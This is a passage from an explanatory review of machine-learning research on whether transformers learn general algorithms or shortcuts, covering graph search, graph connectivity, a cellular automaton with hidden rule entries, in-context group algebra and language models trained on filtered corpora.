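They trained a separate six-layer transformer on each distribution, using 883 million graphs with up to 41 vertices. They trained a fourth network only on balanced graphs with a lookahead of 12 or less. The last five columns of the table give accuracy on new balanced graphs.

| Trained on | Naive test | Star test | L = 4 | L = 5 | L = 14 | L = 16 | L = 20 |
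|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | 99% | 81% | 93% | 26% | 51% | 50% | 49% |
| Star | 65% | 100% | 99% | 100% | 99% | 99% | 100% |
| Balanced | 99% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 99% | 99% | 97% |
| Balanced, L up to 12 | 99% | 98% | 100% | 100% | 96% | 67% | 49% |

The network trained on naive graphs scored 99% on a held-out test from the same distribution, and no one could have predicted the 26% from that score. Its higher scores at long lookaheads don't mean that it searched better there, because guessing also succeeds more often. A graph of 41 vertices has room for only two branches of 20 edges, so guessing gives about 50%.

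The third row is strong evidence that transformers can learn to search, because the same architecture succeeded on nearly everything when the training graphs changed. Saparov and colleagues also rewrote the edges as sentences such as "If Alex is a wumpus, then Alex is a vumpus", and training went much the same way.

It is less clear that the network trained on naive graphs had learned to guess. Saparov and colleagues designed the balanced distribution to make shortcuts useless, but it also contains far more long searches, and they attribute the naive network's failure to a shortage of those. The star distribution helps to separate the two explanations. Naive graphs are varied but include few long searches, balanced graphs offer both variety and long searches, and star graphs have long searches but little variety. The network trained on star graphs scored only 65% on naive graphs. It may have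 relied on there being only one way back from the goal.

Even training on the balanced data did not produce a search of unlimited length. The network trained on lookaheads up to 12 still did well at 13 (99%) and 14 (96%), but its accuracy fell to 84% at 15 and to about 50% from 17 onwards.

### How the network searches

Saparov and colleagues also investigated which algorithm their networks had learned. They hypothesized that it was one they call path-merging, which searches from every vertex at the same time. In this algorithm, the network keeps a set for each vertex, containing the vertices reachable from it or, if the search runs backwards, the vertices from which it can be reached. Each layer expands a vertex's set by copying in the set of another vertex at the edge of that set. The copying uses attention, the operation by which a transformer moves information between positions in its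 input.

In the network trained on all lookaheads, the search appeared to run backwards. If every merge uses the largest sets available, the first four layers work like this along a path:

| Layer | Each vertex copies from | Its set then reaches back |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | the vertex 1 step before it | 1 step |
| 2 | the vertex 1 step before it | 2 steps |
| 3 | the vertex 2 steps before it | 4 steps |
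| 4 | the vertex 4 steps before it | 8 steps |

The distance covered can double with each layer, so a few layers can span a long path. Using probes, Vompa and Tammet had found signs of a similar merging of rules in some of their puzzles.

To test the hypothesis, the researchers took one input at a time and set individual attention weights to zero or to a large value. If the score of the network's answer dropped, or if an important operation in the last layer changed, they marked that weight as important. They then worked out what each important operation depended on by replacing a vertex's name in the input or removing information about its position. Finally, they checked whether the operations formed an unbroken chain of merges that carried every vertex on the correct path through to the final output.

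In the network trained on all lookaheads, the method found such a chain in 92% to 99% of the examples at each lookahead tested. In an untrained network, it found one in at most 5%, so it doesn't simply find merges everywhere.

However, the method also found the chain in 88% of examples with a lookahead of 5 in the network trained on naive graphs, which got only 26% of such problems right. Finding the chain is therefore not enough to show that a network will answer correctly. The share of merges that used the largest sets available separates the two networks better. At that lookahead, it was 73% in the network trained on balanced graphs and 23% in the one trained on naive graphs. The naive data seem to have taught a short-range version of the same search rather than an unrelated trick.

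This may also explain the limit at 14. Six layers of full doubling would cover much more than 14 steps, but training only on lookaheads up to 12 does not require every merge to be as large as possible. Saparov and colleagues add that their networks may use other procedures alongside path-merging on some examples.

### Larger graphs

Training was less reliable on graphs larger than 41 vertices. Saparov and colleagues trained eight-layer networks on balanced graphs of different maximum sizes, with 14 random seeds for each size and 236 million examples. As the graphs approached 50 vertices, the share of networks that reached 99.5% accuracy on their training distribution fell close to zero. Eight layers of merging are more than enough to find paths in such graphs, so the networks could represent the algorithm, but training on the larger graphs rarely produced it.

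The researchers trained networks of several widths, from 0.9 million to 60.4 million parameters, on graphs of up to 31 vertices. They found no clear relation between a network's size and the amount of training it needed to learn the task.

They also let the network write out its search, which should be easier because each step requires less work. Depth-first search follows a branch until it ends, then backs up to the last vertex with an unexplored branch and continues from there. Three layers were enough to learn this at every graph size tested, but learning still became harder as the graphs grew. Larger networks needed fewer examples but used more computation in total, because each example took more. In another format, the network first chose a visited vertex with unexplored neighbours and then named one of those neighbours. On large graphs, it did well at choosing the vertex but poorly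 at naming the neighbour.

### Why graphs can be too hard to learn from

The balanced distribution adds harder graphs to the training data. *Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity* (Ye, Fu and colleagues, 2026) instead recommends removing the hardest ones. Its networks have to report whether a path connects each pair of vertices in an undirected graph.

Researchers trained a two-layer transformer on random graphs with 20 vertices, in which each possible edge had an 8% chance of occurring. On new graphs of this kind, the network nearly always got every pair of vertices right. The researchers then tested it on graphs made of two separate chains of ten vertices, and on graphs made of two separate groups of ten, where every vertex has an edge to every other vertex in its group. The network got hardly any of these graphs completely right.

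The network had learned to use the degree of each vertex, which is its number of edges. In a random graph, two vertices with high degrees usually have a path between them. In the two separate groups, all the vertices have high degrees, but no path connects the groups.

To find out whether the architecture was to blame, Ye and colleagues calculated how far a transformer can search. Let $A$ be a table with a 1 in row $i$ and column $j$ if $i = j$ or if an edge joins $i$ and $j$, and a 0 otherwise. The corresponding entry of the matrix power $A^k$ is positive exactly when $i$ and $j$ are at most $k$ steps apart. In the simplified transformer that they analyse, a layer can multiply three copies of the matrix it receives. One layer therefore gives $A^3$, two layers give $(A^3)^3 = A^9$, and $L$ layers give $A^{3^L}$. (Here $L$ is the number of layers, not the lookahead.)

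A network with $L$ layers can provably handle every graph with a diameter of up to $3^L$, but if its weights are not negative, it provably makes a mistake on some graph with a diameter of $3^L + 1$. Trained networks matched the theory even without that restriction on their weights. With two layers, they were at least 99% accurate for vertices up to 9 steps apart but unreliable beyond that, and with three layers the limit was 27. An ordinary two-layer transformer also had a limit of 9.

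The two chains of ten vertices each have a diameter of exactly 9. Two layers are enough for this diameter, so the failure must have come from training.

### An algorithmic part and a degree-counting part

Ye and colleagues prove that if a layer of their simplified transformer treats all vertices alike, its weights have the form

$$W = P \otimes I + Q \otimes J.$$

Here $I$ is the identity matrix, $J$ is a matrix of ones, and $P$ and $Q$ are small matrices that determine how strongly the layer uses each of them. (The symbol $\otimes$ means that each number in the small matrix multiplies a whole copy of the large one.) The part with $I$ combines information only between vertices that share neighbours, and it produces the powers of $A$ that solve the task. The part with $J$ adds up information from the whole graph regardless of where the edges are. For example,

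$$(AJA)_{ij} = d_i d_j,$$

where $d_i$ is the number of ones in row $i$ of $A$, which is the degree of vertex $i$ plus one. This is the shortcut written as a formula. Networks that started from random weights came close to this form after training.

The training examples then decide which part grows:

- For a connected pair at most $3^L$ steps apart, both parts can give the right answer.
- For a pair with no path between them, the degree-counting part wrongly predicts one. Training on such pairs weakens it.
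- For a connected pair more than $3^L$ steps apart, the algorithmic part finds nothing. Only the degree-counting part can reduce the error, so training on such pairs strengthens it.

A two-layer network learns nothing about search from two vertices that are 12 steps apart, only that vertices with many edges tend to have a path between them. Ye and colleagues prove that training completely removes the degree-counting part of the network if unconnected pairs push against it more strongly than other pairs push toward it.

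The remedy is to leave out every training graph with a diameter above $3^L$. In a one-layer network, the algorithmic part then grew to nearly 100% of the weights, by a measure based on their squares. An ordinary two-layer transformer learned to handle the two chains when it was trained only on graphs with a diameter of up to 9, but never did when it was trained on all graphs. The restricted training also improved its results on the two fully connected groups.

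High degrees still go with connected pairs in the graphs that remain, so this is neither balancing nor quite filtering in the usual sense. The shortcut stays informative, but the network no longer needs it, and relying on it causes errors on the remaining unconnected pairs.

For one-layer networks, whose limit is 3, a maximum diameter of 3 worked best overall among the cut-offs tested (2, 3 and 4). With a maximum of 2, the networks solved the shorter chains in the test but not the longer ones. With 4, they struggled to learn the algorithm. A small share of graphs that were too hard did no harm, and the networks still answered perfectly on the chains as long as the algorithmic part made up more than about 90% of the weights.

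The proofs cover a simplified transformer under several assumptions, and the evidence for ordinary transformers comes from small experiments. The remedy also requires knowing each example's difficulty and the network's limit. This is easy for generated graphs, but nobody has such a measure for ordinary text.

### Adding hard graphs or removing them

The two prescriptions mostly apply to different situations, so they conflict less than they seem to. The naive graphs of Saparov and colleagues were well within what a six-layer network could handle, so adding longer searches helped. The random graphs of Ye and colleagues included some that no two-layer network could solve by searching, and removing those helped. Both results support training on the full range of problems up to the network's limit, with few or none beyond it. The poor results with a maximum diameter of 2 show the same kind of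 failure as the network that stopped at a lookahead of 14.

The networks of Saparov and colleagues had more than enough layers, so the capacity limit doesn't explain their trouble with larger graphs. Too little feedback may be part of the reason. Each graph in the search task comes with only one answer, whereas a 20-vertex graph in the connectivity task comes with 400, one for each entry in the table, and many of those concern vertices only a few steps apart. Frydenlund's finding that networks need easier subproblems fits this explanation, but nobody has tested it by giving those networks more answers per graph.

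### A proof that training can find a search algorithm

In *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search* (November 2026), Ma and Sojoudi analyze depth-first search with written-out steps mathematically. They prove that for a single layer to do this on graphs with many edges, the product of the number of attention heads (units that each perform their own attention), the width and the numerical precision must grow at least in proportion to $N^2$, where $N$ is the number of vertices. With two layers, growth in proportion to $N \log N$ is enough.

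In their two-layer construction, the first layer copies information from the previous position, so that both ends of each edge are available together. The second layer has two heads. One gives a high score to every neighbour that the search hasn't visited yet, and the other gives a lower score to the vertex the search came from. The network therefore backtracks only when the current vertex has no unvisited neighbours.

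Further layers allow the network to check whether the goal is nearby before it chooses a branch. With $k \ge 3$ layers, it can look ahead

$$1 + 2^{k-3}$$

steps, which is 2 steps for three layers and 9 for six. As in path-merging, each additional layer roughly doubles the range.

Ma and Sojoudi also prove that training can find the two-layer algorithm. Their training graphs differ only in the names of the vertices. In each graph, a short chain leads to a hub with several dead ends, and the search has to visit every dead end and then back out of the hub. As training continues, the network's error approaches zero on every directed graph with the same number of vertices. In an experiment with 16 vertices, the trained network eventually chose the right move at all 64,325 test steps from 300 random graphs.

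Ma and Sojoudi fix the first layer in advance and train only part of the second, from a specially chosen starting point. Because the data is symmetric, training in effect adjusts just eight numbers, which leaves the network few ways to represent a shortcut. This may explain why one shape is enough here, even though the network trained only on star graphs did poorly on naive ones. The theorem shows what a carefully prepared network learns from these graphs, but not that the same graphs would teach an ordinary transformer to search. Ma and Sojoudi name training the whole network on more varied graphs as the next step.

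Backing out of the hub may be essential. *Agentic Transformers Provably Learn to Search via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) analyses a network that explores trees it cannot see in advance. Training on trees of depth 1 teaches it most of depth-first search, but it doesn't reliably move back up after trying every branch below an intermediate vertex, which trees of depth 1 don't have. A second stage of training on trees of depth 2 teaches it to do this, and it can then handle deeper trees. The training examples could be smaller than the test problems, but they had to include every kind of move.

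### Which claims about scale still stand

Saparov and colleagues showed that widening small transformers, up to about 60 million parameters, did not make balanced graphs easier to learn. They conclude that making transformers larger will probably not give them robust search abilities, but they acknowledge that their result doesn't settle what much larger networks can learn.

It also leaves open the effect of adding layers, which matters more in theory because each layer multiplies the distance that a network can search. On Vompa and Tammet's puzzles, deeper networks transferred much better once the training included proofs, which suggests that adding layers can help in practice. But depth does not make up for unsuitable data. When Ye and colleagues added layers while training on unrestricted random graphs, none of the networks learned to handle the chains and the fully connected groups. A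 deeper network can search farther, so the same graphs may no longer contain enough examples near its limit.

*Reasoning Models Reason Well, Until They Don't* (Rameshkumar, Huang and colleagues, 2025) reports tests of large language models that reason at length before answering. One of them, OpenAI's o3-mini, solved 99% of the hard problems in an existing graph benchmark, compared with 75% for GPT-4o, which doesn't reason in this way. But the average lookahead in that benchmark was below 2. On new graphs with lookaheads from 2 to 800, the reasoning models' accuracy dropped abruptly at some point as the lookahead increased. Those models are now well out of date, so these results don't show where current models would fail. Benchmarks can still be easier than they look, though, because a graph with many vertices can have a very short lookahead.

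The most broadly supported claim is that learning to search gets harder as graphs grow. Saparov and colleagues found this both with and without written-out steps, and Frydenlund found it for star graphs under several training methods. Ma and Sojoudi's theorem rules out one explanation, that gradient-based training can never find a general search algorithm. The difficulty could remain, though, because the constants in the theorem's error bound depend on the number of vertices, and the theorem doesn't establish how quickly the required training grows with that number.

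## Tasks where similarity and fixed word meanings are no help

A network may answer a new question by comparing it with similar questions in its training data. It may also rely on what it has stored about each symbol, such as the size of the number "7". Both methods often work, so a good score doesn't show whether the network could answer correctly without them. Researchers have built one dataset in which relying on similar examples leads to the wrong answer, and another in which the symbols have no fixed meanings.

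### Evidence that networks use similar examples

Hu, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Case-Based or Rule-Based*, trained the small language model GPT-2 to add two numbers from 0 to 99. When they withheld a random 30% of the sums from training, the network got all of them right. They then withheld a block of 441 sums in which both numbers were from 40 to 60. This left more than 95% of the sums for training, but the network failed in the middle of the block. It did well near the edges, where the training set contained similar sums. With a block half as wide, it made no mistakes.

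Larger models had similar gaps. Letting GPT-2 write out the addition digit by digit only changed which sums it failed. It then failed 47 + 48, for example, which requires adding 4, 4 and a carried 1 in the tens column. That step occurs only in sums inside the block.

Hu and colleagues conclude that transformers solve problems such as addition by referring to similar cases instead of applying a rule. This is a reasonable claim about how the networks they trained work, but it doesn't show what transformers could learn from other data. No training example depended on the sums left out of the training data, so a network could get those sums wrong without having a higher training error.

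### A rule on which similar examples mislead

Gray's experiment makes those errors matter. It uses a cellular automaton, which here is a row of 101 cells that each contain 0 or 1 and change step by step. A cell's next value depends on its current value and those of its two neighbours. In the main experiment, the rule is parity (also called XOR), so a cell's next value is 1 if an odd number of these three cells contain 1.

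Three cells can form eight patterns, so a table with eight entries describes the whole rule. Gray hides one entry by never scoring the network's predictions for cells where that pattern occurs. Suppose the hidden pattern is 011, for which the correct answer is 0:

| Pattern | Next value | Cells that differ from 011 |
|---|---|---|
| 010 | 1 | 1 |
| 001 | 1 | 1 |
| 111 | 1 | 1 |
| 000 | 0 | 2 |
| 101 | 0 | 2 |
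| 110 | 0 | 2 |
| 100 | 1 | 3 |
| 011 | hidden (0) | – |

The three patterns most similar to 011 all have the answer 1, but the correct answer is 0. Including more patterns doesn't help, because the wrong answer still has a majority of three to two among the nearest five and four to three among all seven. The same thing happens whichever entry Gray hides, because changing one cell always flips the answer.

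Weighting the votes by similarity doesn't help either. Let $w_1$, $w_2$ and $w_3$ be the weights of patterns that differ from the hidden one in one, two and three cells. The votes for the right answer minus those for the wrong one come to

$$3w_2 - 3w_1 - w_3.$$

If no weight is negative and a closer pattern never counts for less than a more distant one, this can't be greater than zero. Gray also proves a version for patterns of any length $n$. A common way to measure similarity multiplies the weight by some factor $r$ between 0 and 1 for each cell that differs. The balance of votes is then

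$$\sum_{d=1}^{n}\binom{n}{d}(-r)^d = (1-r)^n - 1,$$

which is always negative, so the wrong answer wins.

Another proof covers random forests, which are collections of decision trees. A decision tree sorts the patterns into groups by checking the values of certain cells. If the tree leaves at least one cell unchecked for a group, that group's patterns are split evenly between the two answers. Hiding a pattern removes one example of its right answer, so most of the patterns left in its group have the wrong answer.

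### How later steps reveal the hidden entry

The network receives the starting row and predicts the next four, using each predicted row as the input for the one after it. Suppose it predicts a 1 where the hidden entry requires a 0. Training doesn't score that prediction, but the cell helps determine three cells in the following row, and training scores most of those. If the network has learned the rest of the table, its wrong guess will usually make some of those predictions wrong.

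No training example therefore shows the hidden entry, but a learner could infer it from indirect evidence in the data. Someone who knows the other seven entries has only two possible tables to compare, and running both for two steps will normally show which one fits. Gray checked this with an equation solver. One step never determined the hidden values, but two steps determined them in every sample, with about 31 equations for 12.5 unknown cells on average.

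Gray trained a two-layer transformer with ten random seeds for each hidden pattern and counted a run as a success if the model got the pattern right at least 70% of the time. Gray ran the longer training only for patterns on which every run had failed.

| Hidden pattern | Successes after 50 epochs | Successes after 220 epochs |
|---|---|---|
| 010 or 101 | 8 of 20 | not run |
| 001, 011, 100 or 110 | 0 of 40 | 40 of 40 |
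| 000 or 111 | 0 of 20 | 7 of 20 |
| All | 8 of 80 | 47 of 60 |

(An epoch is one pass through the training data.) Each row of the table contains patterns that can be turned into one another by reversing the order of the cells or swapping the 0s and 1s. XOR treats such patterns alike, and their success rates were almost identical within each row, so the differences between rows are probably due to the patterns rather than luck with the seeds.

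In the example Gray plots, accuracy on the hidden pattern stayed near zero until the network got about 85% of the scored cells right, and then rose sharply. According to Gray, before this point the network makes so many other mistakes that those caused by the hidden entry don't stand out.

### Controls

Gray gave random forests the same starting rows. With 500 trees, the forests were right about the visible patterns but got at most 0.4% of the hidden cases right. A method that copies the answer of the most similar complete row scored about 42%, below the 50% expected from a coin flip.

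To measure how much the later steps matter, Gray used a different rule, in which a cell's next value depends on five cells. The rule's table has 32 entries, and Gray hid eight of them.

| Training | Accuracy on hidden entries | Successful runs |
|---|---|---|
| One step | 63.1% | 0 of 10 |
| Several steps, with predictions rounded to 0 or 1 | 65.5% | 1 of 10 |
| Several steps, with predictions kept as probabilities | 96.7% | 10 of 10 |

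Always giving the more common answer would score 62.5%, so one-step training taught the network essentially nothing about the hidden entries. Keeping the probabilities helps because a small change in a guess then slightly changes the later errors, so the training algorithm can determine which way to adjust the weights. But it isn't essential, since on another three-cell rule, 10 of 60 runs succeeded with rounding on patterns where a vote of the three nearest neighbours is wrong.

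The proofs about similarity don't cover the five-cell rule, so the 96.7% is evidence that multi-step training helps, but not evidence against interpolation. The five-cell rule was also easier to learn, probably because 24 visible entries constrain the hidden ones more than seven do. Every run succeeded when Gray hid 14 of the 32 entries, but none succeeded with 16 hidden.

Gray also analysed two networks that had reached 100% on the XOR rule. A formula with eight coefficients matched their behaviour with zero error. Gray presents this as confirmation that they compute XOR, but such a formula can match any table with eight entries, so the fit adds no evidence beyond the perfect accuracy. The probes are more informative. The correct answer was barely readable after the first layer (56.8%, where guessing gives 50%) but almost always readable after the second (98.4%). The values of the neighbouring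 cells became partly readable after the first layer. These results are consistent with the first layer gathering the neighbours' values and the second combining them.

### How much of the interpolation view survives

The network may interpolate between its own internal representations of the patterns, and there is some evidence for this. When Gray trained random forests on the activity after the final layer, they predicted the hidden answers with 94% to 100% accuracy, compared with 0% from the raw patterns. But the network had to compute a representation in which similarity was useful, and similarity between the inputs can't explain how it did that.

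Gray's result refutes the claim that transformers can only base their answers on similar training inputs. It doesn't show that they can find a rule without evidence, because the hidden entry could be deduced and training penalised wrong guesses about it. It is also compatible with Hu and colleagues' results, since their training set didn't penalise wrong guesses about the missing sums. Gray accepts that transformers often rely on similarity when it works.

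Gray also tried a less artificial kind of gap, using integers from 0 to 63 and seven operations, such as XOR, AND and shifting the bits by one place. Each problem chains two operations, and the network must work out which two from five given numbers and write down the intermediate results. Gray left out one of the 49 possible pairs at a time. The networks averaged 41.8% on the missing pair, while the best similarity-based method averaged 4.3%. Here too, accuracy fell when the networks didn't write the intermediate results, from 73.2% to 29.1% with XOR followed by OR as the missing pair.

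This is weaker evidence against interpolation than the XOR table. There is no proof that similarity must fail, and the network saw both operations in other pairs, so it only had to combine familiar parts in a new way.

### Letters with new meanings in every sequence

A transformer represents each symbol by a list of numbers called an embedding. If "7" always means seven, training can store useful information about seven in that symbol's embedding. Networks that learn arithmetic with fixed symbols often do this, for example by arranging the embeddings around a circle. *In-Context Algebra* (Todd, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2025) examines what a network learns when it can't store a symbol's meaning in its embedding.

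Their problems come from groups. A group is a set with an operation that combines any two elements into an element of the set. The hours on a clock form a group under addition, where 9 + 5 = 2. Every group has an identity element, which leaves the others unchanged, as adding 12 hours does on a clock. Every element also has an inverse that undoes it, and the operation is associative, so $(xy)z = x(yz)$. The turns and flips of a square also form a group, but their order can matter, so $xy$ and $yx$ may differ.

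The training groups had between 3 and 10 elements. To write a sequence, the program:

1. picks one or more groups with at most 16 elements in total,
2. assigns each element a different letter at random, from a set of 16 letters,
3. writes 200 randomly chosen facts, such as "kb = i", which means that k combined with b gives i.

The letter k might stand for 0 in one sequence and for 3 in the next. There are about 29 billion ways to assign the elements of a ten-element group to 16 letters, so the network can't prepare for each one separately. It has to work out what the letters mean from the facts in the sequence. Its embeddings can help it tell the letters apart, but they have no stable meanings to store. (There was one small exception. The letter "a" never stood for the identity in training, which allowed the researchers to test it in an unfamiliar role.)

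*Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks* (2026) describes this kind of design as a symmetry. Consistently swapping the letters in a valid sequence produces another valid sequence. A model that depends only on the relations between letters will work equally well on both sequences, and on letters that never appeared in training.

The main network was a four-layer transformer. Given enough facts, it was almost always right, even when the question hadn't appeared earlier in the sequence in either order. It did nearly as well on eight-element groups that weren't in the training data.

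### Copying remained a shortcut

A network can still copy answers from earlier in the sequence when the letters are randomised. A ten-element group has only 100 questions, so if a sequence contains only that group, the chance that a question has already appeared among 200 earlier facts is $1 - 0.99^{200}$, or about 87%. Todd and colleagues found that, across the training distribution, the network could copy the answer to about 90% of questions after 200 facts, and to 45% after 50.

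Copying an earlier answer always works when the same question has already appeared, but it doesn't help on a test without repeats. The network first learned to copy, and later in training its accuracy jumped on questions whose answers it couldn't copy, so the shortcut didn't prevent it from learning other methods. This is probably because training scores every answer in a sequence, including the early ones, where fewer questions are repeats.

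The researchers also varied the chance of adding further groups to a sequence, keeping the architecture and seed the same. More groups mean more possible questions and fewer repeats. Networks trained on mixtures with more groups had a higher training error, but they learned sooner to answer questions without copying, and tended to end up more accurate on them. The researchers ran each setting only once, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

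### Test sets for one procedure at a time

Several procedures often produce the same answer on a random sequence. For example, if the question is dp and the sequence contains both "dp = p" and "dc = c", the network could copy p from the first fact, or infer from the second that d is the identity, so dp must be p.

Cancellation is another procedure, and it uses the fact that combining one element of a group with two different elements always gives two different results. If a group consists of a, b and c, and the sequence contains "ba = b" and "bc = a", then bb can be neither b nor a, so it must be c.

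Todd and colleagues built five test sets, each with the facts needed for one procedure. The sets for identity, cancellation and associativity leave out facts that would allow copying.

| Procedure | How it answers the question xy | 5 facts | 50 facts | 200 facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copying | "xy = z" appeared earlier | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Reversed copying | "yx = z" appeared earlier | 92% | 98% | 99% |
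| Identity | "xw = w" shows that x is the identity, so xy = y | 94% | 99% | 98% |
| Cancellation | Other facts rule out every answer except z | 57% | 97% | 76% |
| Associativity | "gh = y", "xg = f" and "fh = z" together give xy = z | 65% | 60% | 40% |

They also wrote a program for each procedure, applied the programs in a fixed order, and counted how many questions each one could answer that the earlier ones couldn't. The figures are averages over sequences of different lengths.

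| | Ordinary sequences | Sequences without copyable answers |
|---|---|---|
| Copying | 67.9% | – |
| Reversed copying | 12.1% | – |
| Identity | 4.2% | 28.7% |
| Cancellation | 2.7% | 39.1% |
| Associativity | 3.6% | 16.9% |
| All procedures | 90.4% | 84.7% |
| The network's accuracy | 92.4% | 87.3% |

On ordinary sequences, a network that could only copy would get 80% of the answers right. A high score on an ordinary test would therefore be weak evidence that the network had learned anything about groups.

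Coverage shows what a procedure could explain, but not whether the network uses it. In the right-hand column, the network beats the five programs by only 2.6 points, but that figure assumes the network answers every associativity question correctly. If it gets about 60% of those right, as in the targeted test with 50 facts, around nine points of its accuracy need another explanation. The network may rule out some possible answers and guess among the rest.

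### Changing what the attention heads contribute

Todd and colleagues intervened on the network's attention heads to find out which procedures it uses. They ran the network on a sequence with a copyable answer and on one without, then inserted one head's output from the first run into the second. One head in the last layer raised the probability of the copied letter by 0.91 on average, and no other head raised it by more than 0.08. The same head had the largest effect on reversed copying (0.48).

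This head copies an answer whether or not it is right. When the researchers inserted a false fact that contradicted a true one, the head favoured both answers. In groups where the order matters, reversed copying often gives the wrong answer, and the head favoured the correct letter in only 32.5% of the sequences that contained a reversed fact. In 97% of those sequences, it favoured the letter it attended to most. Reversed copying is therefore a shortcut inside this head, and other parts of the network have to correct it.

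Recognising the identity involves two heads: one raises the scores of both letters in the question, and the copying head lowers the score of the letter that earlier facts show to be the identity. The researchers tested this on 5,000 questions that did not involve the identity. Adding a particular pattern to the last attention layer's output made the network answer with one of the question's own letters 99.2% of the time. When they also inserted a false fact that made the left-hand letter look like the identity, the network chose the right-hand letter 96.1% of the time. When the false fact was about the right-hand letter instead, it chose the left-hand one 79.6% of the time.

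For cancellation, the network seems to track both the letters in the relevant group and the letters that earlier facts rule out. The researchers searched for a small part of the last attention layer's activity that carries each set, and swapped it between sequences. If the hypothesis is right, the answer should change to the one letter that, after the swap, is in the group and not ruled out. This happened in over 99% of cases when they swapped the group members. The success rate for swapping the ruled-out letters was only about 75%, but it was almost perfect once they excluded questions involving the identity, which is further evidence that the network handles the identity separately.

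The researchers trained the search to produce the expected answers, so success alone is less impressive than it looks. But the same search failed in most other parts of the network, which suggests that its success depends on which part is searched.

A test on quasigroups also supports the finding. Quasigroups obey cancellation but don't have to be associative, and none appeared in training. When the network couldn't copy an answer, it got at most 50% of the quasigroup questions right. But on the questions that cancellation could answer, it reached 100% accuracy with about 50 facts.

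### The weak result on associativity

Associativity was the last of the tested skills to improve during training. The researchers describe it as only partly learned, and even that may overstate what was learned. Accuracy fell from 65% with five facts to 40% with 200, although the necessary facts were present each time. Length may be part of the problem, since accuracy on cancellation also fell in the longest sequences. But ruling out a few letters and guessing could produce similar scores without any use of associativity.

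Overall accuracy doesn't reveal this weakness. When Todd and colleagues varied the number of layers, a four-layer network and an eight-layer one both scored 99.4% on questions without copyable answers. On the associativity questions, the four-layer network scored 85.9% and the eight-layer one 51.6%.

*Recombination without composition leads to systematic limits of meta-learned neural networks* (November 2026) reports a similar weakness in networks trained on many small tasks with changing symbols. The networks handled new symbol assignments and could apply each of two demonstrated rules separately, but failed when a question required applying one rule to the result of the other. The sequence lengths and kinds of rule were within the range of the training data.

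## Language corpora with a grammatical construction removed

In the algebra experiment, networks often copied answers that had appeared earlier in a sequence. Language models can do something similar with their training text. A language model assigns a probability to any sequence of words, and researchers often test its grammar with minimal pairs, which are pairs of sentences that differ only in whether they are grammatical. The model passes if it gives the grammatical sentence the higher probability. It may pass because it has learned the rule, or because it uses the shortcut of reproducing a pattern that appeared many times in its training text, perhaps with the same words.

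Filtered-corpus training, also called controlled rearing, takes that shortcut away:

1. Write a filter, a program that finds every sentence containing the construction.
2. Delete those sentences, and often add other text so that the corpus stays the same size.
3. Train one model on the original corpus and a matching one on the filtered corpus.
4. Compare the two on minimal pairs that test the construction.

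The deleted sentences are direct evidence, because they show the construction itself. If the second model still does well, it must have relied on indirect evidence, which is other sentences from which it could infer the construction. (The filter may also have missed some direct evidence, so researchers have to check it.)

Warstadt and Bowman's proposed test with nested clauses follows this plan. In a seminar talk, Warstadt (2023) described a "language deprivation" experiment on how English forms questions by moving a verb such as "is" or "can" to the front. The experiment used 48 models, three for each combination of text type (written or spoken), corpus size (four sizes from one million to one billion words), and whether the direct evidence was included.

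### Fifteen phenomena on Wikipedia

Patil, Jumelet and colleagues (2024) applied the method much more broadly in *Filtered Corpus Training (FiCT) Shows that Language Models Can Generalize from Indirect Evidence*. They removed the direct evidence for 15 grammatical phenomena, one at a time, from a Wikipedia corpus of about 83 million words. They tested the models on BLiMP, a large collection of minimal pairs that a program generated from templates. According to Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2026), who reused the corpus and filters in *Where's the Indirect Evidence?*, removing all the direct evidence generally had only modest effects. In *Finding Structure in Language Models*, a thesis with a chapter on the method, Jumelet (2024) also concludes that language models can generalise from indirect evidence.

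How impressive a model's success is depends on the filter. The filter for agreement between words such as "this" and the noun that follows ("this sketch" but not "this sketches") removes the construction only when the noun is in BLiMP's vocabulary. Phrases like "those products" stay in the corpus, so the model only has to extend a familiar pattern to other nouns. Another filter removes sentences with words like "themselves" when the subject contains a relative clause, as in "the patients who left investigated themselves", but the model still sees "themselves" in simpler sentences. Success in these cases takes more than repeating what was in the corpus, but the corpus still contains sentences very similar to the test sentences.

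### "A beautiful five days"

Misra and Mahowald (2024), in *Language Models Learn Rare Phenomena from Less Rare Phenomena*, studied a rarer construction, as in "a beautiful five days", where "a" goes with a plural noun and the adjective comes before the number instead of after it. They found 2,448 such phrases in a corpus of 100 million words, or about one in 5,000 utterances.

The test used 2,027 examples that people had rated as clearly acceptable. For each one, the model had to score the correct phrase above four corrupted versions. For "a beautiful five days", these would be "a five beautiful days", "beautiful five days", "a five days" and "a beautiful days". The score corrected for the length of the phrase and for how common its individual words are. Models trained on the whole corpus succeeded on about 70% of the examples. Accuracy fell to 47% when the 2,448 phrases were removed from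 the corpus.

Misra and Mahowald give chance as 6.25%, which treats the four comparisons as independent coin flips. But all four involve the same correct phrase, so a model that scored the five phrases at random would put the correct one first 20% of the time. The 47% result is well above that. Models that only count sequences of two or four words scored 0%, so familiarity with short sequences can't explain the result.

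In the most convincing comparison, the researchers replaced each of the 2,448 phrases with an ungrammatical one, like "five beautiful a days", and tested whether models learned the scrambled order. The models scored 37% on it, despite having seen it thousands of times. Other models learned the order of "a beautiful five days" better without seeing it at all, so something in the rest of English must support the real construction.

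To find out what, the researchers also deleted possible relatives:

| Also removed | Example | Number removed |
|---|---|---|
| Other words before adjective, number and noun | "the usual forty dollars fine" | 15,781 |
| "A" with a plural expression of quantity | "a few plums" | 55,373 |
| Plural measurements treated as singular | "6 months is a long time" | 62,744 |
| Enough text to make adjectives and numbers equally common after "a" or "an" | – | 571,874 |
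| Random sentences, as a control | – | 571,874 |

Removing the first group made almost no difference. Removing phrases in which a plural measurement acts as a single unit made the unseen construction substantially less likely, and so did balancing adjectives and numbers. Random deletion had a smaller effect, so the loss of text alone can't explain these results.

The effect of balancing suggests that part of the explanation is superficial. Adjectives follow "a" or "an" about 14.6 times as often as numbers do in this corpus, so a model can score "a beautiful five days" above "a five beautiful days" without having learned anything about measurements. The evidence from sentences like "6 months is a long time" is more interesting, because those sentences share an abstract property with the construction but few of its words.

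Training on the construction itself still helped a great deal, and deleting related constructions then mattered much less. The researchers also split the 2,448 phrases into two halves, one with more varied words than the other. Models whose training data included the more varied half generally gave higher scores to new examples.

### Cases where indirect evidence falls short

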